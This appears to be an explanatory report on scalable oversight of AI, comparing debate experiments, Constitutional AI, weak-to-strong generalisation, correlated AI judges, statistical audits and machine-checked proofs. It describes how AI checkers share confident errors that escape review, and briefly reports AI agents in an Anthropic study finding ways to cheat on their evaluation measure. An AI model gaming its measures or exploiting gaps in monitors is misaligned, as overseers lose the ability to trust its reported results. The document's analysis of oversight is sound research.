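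The experiments differ mainly in what the judge could already know. In Khan's experiment, an AI judge that had never seen the story scored 48% without help, so it had to rely on the debate. The facts in Carro's questions were probably in the models' training data, and five leading commercial models scored 85% to 93% before reading any of the debate. A participant who asked one of these models for the answer would have done far better than one who judged the debate. AI models also improved between 2024 and 2026, which gives the later AI judges an advantage.

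The ranking changes when judges are compared by how much debate improved their accuracy. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90% with debate, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, and the other three models showed no clear change. Carro and colleagues concluded that debate helped people and gave mixed results for AI judges. The AI judges were still right much more often than people, which left them less room to improve.

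The two more recent studies also gave AI judges human characteristics, with different results. Rahman and colleagues told GPT-4o to judge as a person with a particular age, education, political stance and set of COVID-19 beliefs, and its accuracy rose from 69.8% to as much as 78.5%. Carro and colleagues told models to hold a true or false belief about the topic, which lowered most models' accuracy to between 50% and 61%. Where the paper gives figures, models with a false belief were right only 6% to 20% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 44% for people who really held such beliefs. The models may have been playing the part they were given, so this gap doesn't show that people are more open-minded.

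AI judges also make some of the same mistakes as people. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates about logic puzzles that its strongest judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro, got wrong. In 11 of them, the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winning argument, but the judge failed to take the criticism into account.

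Elasky and colleagues suggest that an AI judge is more likely to make use of such objections when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. They tested five pairs of models on programming and logic problems that the judge could see in full. Debate beat consultancy in the three pairs where the critic had this advantage, and in those pairs the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, which tended to summarise the objection without testing it.

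A single critique provided nearly all the benefit in this experiment, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. The study had no human judges. If people responded the same way, they could read much less and get the same result, but human judges in the story debates made mistakes by stopping after one round.

### How far these scores are from a training signal

Judges in debate experiments were right roughly 58% to 70% of the time when there was no hidden text for them to learn about. The 1/(1 − 2*e*)² rule for random errors gives the number of labels that training would take at these accuracies. A developer could also ask several people to judge each debate and use the majority verdict. The table assumes that the judges' mistakes are independent.

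| Accuracy of one judge | Labels needed, relative to no errors | Judges for a 90% reliable majority | Judges for a 99% reliable majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | 39 times | about 63 | about 210 |
| 65% | 11 times | about 17 | about 55 |
| 70% | 6 times | 9 | about 30 |

If 63 judges each spent 11 minutes on one debate, that would take more than 11 hours in total. Pooling votes does not save much work either. Labels from Carro's three-person weighted votes are right 65% of the time, compared with 59% for labels from one person. Each pooled label carries about three times as much signal but takes three people to produce.

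The defenders' best argument is that judges do worse without the debate. Carro's judges began at about 48% accuracy, which provides no signal, so even a rise to 59% makes their labels usable. In Rahman's study, the improvement from 63% to 70% would cut the number of labels needed by more than half. A weak signal can be worth paying for if a developer has no other way to get one.

All of this applies only to mistakes that differ from person to person. Among participants who explained their verdicts on Liu's four stories, 72% were right about one story, 66% about another and 51% about a third. Only 29% were right about the fourth, *The Missing Briefcase*, because most made the same mistake. A majority of three judges with 29% accuracy would be right about 20% of the time, and a majority of 25 about 1% of the time.

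A debater rewarded for winning would have a reason to look for questions like that one. None of the experiments with human judges trained debaters against those judges, so their scores come from debates in which nobody had searched for the judges' weak points over thousands of attempts. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results cover average cases, not the worst claims a debater could reach.

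To find out how much accuracy averaging could recover, researchers would need many people to judge each of many debates with known answers. The share of questions that most people got wrong would be the error that adding judges could not remove. The proposed allowance for systematic error in debate requires this kind of figure. Neither of the 2026 studies can provide it, because Liu and colleagues used only four stories, and Carro and colleagues had only about three people judge each of their 100 questions.

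## Handing the checking to AI and auditing a sample

The most common reply to evidence about human limits is that AI systems should do most of the checking, and people should write the rules, audit samples and decide hard cases. Some results support this reply. People took about 11 minutes to judge a short debate about COVID-19, while AI judges need seconds and were more accurate in some debate experiments.

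The case for handing the checking to AI is strongest on attention, consistency and throughput. Claude Code's permission classifier blocked dangerous commands as reliably late in a session as early on. In *SLMJury*, the accuracy of the best small AI judges varied by no more than 0.55% when they were told to be strict, lenient or one of four other characters. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a model that picks from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. It made about 5,000 judgments in 29 seconds for six cents.

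AI judges' skill is less certain. With the correct answer available for comparison, the best judges in *SLMJury* were right 92 to 97% of the time on mathematics, but only 76 to 80% of the time on a test of common sense.

### Principles instead of labels

Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, replaces many human preference labels with written principles:

1. People write a list of principles, such as preferring the less harmful answer.
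2. A model answers provocative requests, criticises its own answers using the principles, and rewrites them. Developers then train it on the rewritten answers.
3. The model compares pairs of new answers and picks the one that fits a principle better.
4. Developers train a reward model on these choices and continue as in RLHF.

The original version reduced human labelling but did not eliminate it. It used AI labels only for harmlessness and kept human labels for helpfulness. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) also point out in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that the method starts with a round of ordinary RLHF.

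Humans still write the principles and check how the model applies them. This takes far less time than labelling, and anyone can read and criticise the principles. If a principle turns out badly, developers can change it and have the model redo every label, whereas with human labellers they would have to pay for new labels.

The disadvantage is that a mistake in a principle, or in the model's reading of it, is repeated in every label it affects. If a model misapplies a principle in 2% of a million comparisons, it produces 20,000 wrong labels, probably wrong in the same direction. Forty contractors who misunderstood the same instruction might make different mistakes. To notice the problem, someone has to read a sample of the model's choices and recognise a bad one even when the model's explanation sounds reasonable.

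### Learning from a weaker supervisor

Another approach assumes that the overseer's labels will often be wrong and relies on the AI system to do better than the overseer. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, tested this by using a small, weak AI model in place of the human. They trained this model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, including the mistaken ones.

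A strong model may already know how to do a task, so the labels only need to show it which task to do. Burns and colleagues called it weak-to-strong generalisation when the student did better than its supervisor. They measured it by the share of the performance gap that the student recovered:

(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct labels. In one image-recognition test, the supervisor scored 56.6% and the student 64.2%, while the ceiling was 74.9%. The student recovered 7.6 of the 18.3 points between the supervisor and the ceiling, or about 42%.

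On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when a GPT-2-level model supervised it. Burns and colleagues then added a term to the training formula that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. For the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, this raised the share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%.

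Students did much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap. RLHF depends on this task, and Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary RLHF would probably work poorly for models much more capable than people.

The students also copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. When the supervisor was much weaker, the student often became more accurate early in training and then less accurate as it learned the supervisor's errors, even before it had seen all the data once. With unlimited data and no correction, a student would learn to imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap.

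Students copy more of a supervisor's errors when those errors are easier to predict. They did better when the wrong labels were random noise, and much worse when the researchers wrote the supervisor's label into each question. Larger students copied fewer errors, but the supervisors were small AI models whose mistakes the students had never studied. Future models will have been trained on enormous amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person would say, including when the person is wrong. Burns and colleagues therefore warned that their results might be too optimistic about human supervisors.

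Later theory supports the distinction between random and systematic error. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) analysed a simple mathematical model in which a student learns from a poorly tuned supervisor. A suitable student can always improve faster with more data than the supervisor did if the supervisor's errors are mostly random, but only in some settings if they are mostly systematic. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) adds that a student inherits the errors it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one.

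Attempts to improve the method have had mixed results. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried several variations, and only a version of the confidence term showed possible signs of consistent improvement. In 2026 Anthropic gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Two human researchers had recovered 23% of the gap between two small open models after a week. The Claude agents recovered 97% in another five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

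The Decoder reported that the gain then disappeared in production. Anthropic also said that the agents had found unexpected ways to cheat on the measure and that the bottleneck in this research was shifting from coming up with ideas to designing good evaluations. Measuring the gap requires correct answers, which developers won't have for work that no person can judge.

### When AI checkers share their mistakes

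Using several AI checkers helps less the more their errors are correlated. The correlation, *ρ*, is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they always fail together. A standard formula from survey statistics converts *n* correlated judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) asked nine leading models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges (9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39)). At that correlation, adding more judges would never raise the equivalent number above about 2.6.

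The panel's majority was right on 72% of 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges of the same ability would have reached about 94%. The best single model was about as accurate as the panel. Asking the models to reason before answering raised the correlation slightly.

Kohli estimates that panels of ten people are equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges on the same kinds of task. This comparison favours people, because the correct answer to each question was defined as the one most of 100 people had chosen, so a mistake that most people share would count as correct.

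More capable models do not seem to solve the problem. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers was better. Each was right 91 to 93% of the time on a standard test, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they were worth about 1.4 independent judges.

Adding three Gemini models raised the number of effective judges to about 1.9 but lowered the accuracy of the majority vote from 93.3% to 90.0%. Adding five small open models as well raised the number to 3.8 and the accuracy to 91.5%, still below the original three. On a second test, about safety, the panel of eleven was more accurate than the original three (71.3% compared with 68.0%). The number of effective judges therefore measures how much evidence a vote contains but doesn't predict how often the vote will be right.

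An AI checker may also give models that resemble it higher marks than they deserve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) had a large Qwen model mark the answers of a small Qwen model and a large Llama model. It marked 71% of the small Qwen's answers as correct and 67% of the Llama's, although the Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% compared with 41%). Across all nine judges, models more similar to the judge received higher marks, even after allowing for accuracy. Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes were becoming more alike as the models improved.

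Rao and Callison-Burch had a checker, Jev, rate essays, chatbot replies and other texts from seven collections that people had already rated, and took its 12 most confident errors from each collection. Three general language models then judged the same 84 cases. Their median verdict matched Jev's wrong answer in 82 of them. Individually, the models gave Jev's wrong answer 96% of the time, compared with the roughly 50% expected if their errors were independent of Jev's.

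Some of the 84 cases may not have been errors. Several people had rated the text in 72 of them, and the raters had disagreed with one another in 62 of those 72. But the pattern was similar in a separate set of 12 confident errors about medical chatbots, where doctors had agreed unanimously on 11. The three models repeated Jev's answer in 32 of the 36 verdicts on that set, when about 10 would have been expected by chance.

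If people review only the cases on which AI checkers disagree or report low confidence, they will miss the confident errors the checkers share. Kohli's nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 questions, which included about 250 of the panel's 280 mistakes. People who reviewed all 681 and always judged correctly would fix about nine in ten mistakes. The other 29 mistakes were among the 319 unanimous verdicts, which nobody would have reviewed.

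### Correcting AI verdicts with a human audit

A random sample avoids this gap because it includes cases where every AI checker agreed. People can judge the sample, compare their verdicts with the AI's, and estimate how often the AI is wrong.

Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, worked out when this takes less human work than auditing without an AI judge. Suppose a developer wants to know what share of a model's answers are right. An AI judge accepts a share *q* of them. Human labels show that it accepts a share *s* of right answers and a share *α* of wrong ones. The true share of right answers is then

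*θ* = (*q* − *α*) / (*s* − *α*)

When GPT-5.5 judged other models' answers to a hard test with images, it accepted 84.4% of the right answers (*s* = 0.844) and 40.2% of the wrong ones (*α* = 0.402). If 40% of the answers were right, GPT-5.5 would accept 0.4 × 84.4% + 0.6 × 40.2%, or about 58%, of them all. The correction, (0.579 − 0.402) / (0.844 − 0.402), recovers the true 40%.

The correction is only as good as the estimates of *s* and *α*, and estimating them uses up human labels. Choi and colleagues compare the two approaches with a ratio. The AI judge saves human labels only if

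*θ*(1 − *θ*)(*s* − *α*)² / [ *θ*√(*s*(1 − *s*)) + (1 − *θ*)√(*α*(1 − *α*)) ]² > 1

In the example, the top of the fraction is 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.442², or 0.047. The bottom is (0.4 × 0.363 + 0.6 × 0.490)², or 0.193. The ratio is about 0.24, so using the judge takes about four times as many human labels as working without it. To estimate the model's accuracy to within five percentage points, a developer would need people to label about 380 random answers without the judge, or about 1,580 to correct GPT-5.5's verdicts.

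The term *s* − *α* is the judge's hit rate minus its false alarm rate, so a judge that separates good work from bad more cleanly saves more labels. Saving labels is harder when faults are rare:

| Share of work that is sound | Judge's hit rate | Judge's false alarm rate | Human labels needed, relative to a plain audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% (the GPT-5.5 example) | 59.8% | 15.6% | 4.1 times |
| 40% | 95% | 5% | 0.24 times |
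| 99% | 90% | 1% | 1.3 times |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1% | 0.15 times |

The monitor in the third row would be excellent by most standards, but it saves nothing. When only 1% of the work is faulty, a small uncertainty about the false alarm rate is as large as the fault rate the developer wants to measure.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they leave out the cost of AI verdicts and the work of collecting enough sound and faulty examples to test the judge on. If 1% of the work is faulty, finding 100 faulty examples by random sampling means reading about 10,000 items.

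Choi and colleagues tried 56 pairings of a judge and a model on a test of general knowledge and reasoning, and only six met the condition. On the test with images, none of the 56 pairings did. The best case was GPT-5.5 judging a small, much older Llama model, which would have saved about 31% of the labels. Developers who oversee their newest model usually have no stronger model to judge it.

Other statistical methods give the AI verdicts less weight when they prove uninformative. But Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the AI judge is no more capable than the model it judges.

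Auditors can also get a more precise estimate from the same number of human labels without using a judge. Choi and colleagues grouped GPT-5.5's answers by the model's stated confidence and sampled from each group in proportion to its size. With 200 human labels, the typical error in the estimated accuracy was 2.5 percentage points, about the same as a simple random sample of 250 labels would give. The method worked even for models whose stated confidence was badly wrong, because the confidence was used only to form the groups.

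All of these calculations treat the human labels as correct. If auditors catch 70% of faults, a model with faults in 10% of its work will appear to have faults in only 7%, and adding more AI verdicts won't correct the figure. An audit also estimates how often faults occur but doesn't remove those outside the sample. By the rule of three, if auditors find no faults in 1,000 cases, the failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

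### Proofs that a computer can check

Some work can be checked without a human judging each step. A proof written in a language such as Lean is detailed enough for a small, well-tested program to check that each step follows from the earlier ones. The result doesn't depend on whether a person or an AI system wrote the proof, or on how persuasive the argument sounds. A person still has to read the statement and its definitions to make sure they express the intended claim.

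Having AI do the checking and auditing a sample can save people a lot of reading. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day over a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, October 2026). About 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (November 2026).

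That leaves nearly 400 papers without such code. If each one took a specialist 20 hours to check, all of them would take about 8,000 hours, or four years of full-time work. If a wrong sign makes a step in a proof false, a proof checker can reject that step in seconds. But if the wrong sign is in the statement of the theorem, the checker will accept a correct proof of the wrong theorem, and only a reader can notice the mistake.

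The same method works for some properties of software. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described a project with Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases it first had to fix bugs it had found. Work like this used to take experts years. Verifying the seL4 operating system kernel, for example, took 20 person-years.

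One of the new proofs shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The guarantee is strong, but someone who relies on it has to notice that it doesn't cover programs with several threads, larger inputs or other kinds of error. A reader who overlooks one of these limits may trust the library in a situation that nobody has verified.

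Proofs could strengthen the software around an AI system. For example, developers could try to prove that a sandbox blocks every unapproved network connection, or that an agent can't send a file derived from private invoices. The overseer would then approve one rule instead of judging thousands of actions. Someone would still have to decide which connections and files to allow. A proof about software also assumes that the hardware works as described.

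Many central questions in alignment have no such statement to prove. Nobody has a formal definition of a helpful answer, or of flattery, that a computer could check against a conversation. Whether "Clean up the PR" gave an agent permission to overwrite a project's history depends on what the user meant. Whether a model is pursuing a hidden goal depends on what counts as a goal inside a neural network, which researchers disagree about. Someone has to judge from the evidence whether an experiment on today's model predicts how a more capable one will behave. A developer could replace any of these questions with a narrower claim that a computer can check, but a person would have to decide whether the claim was close enough to the original question.
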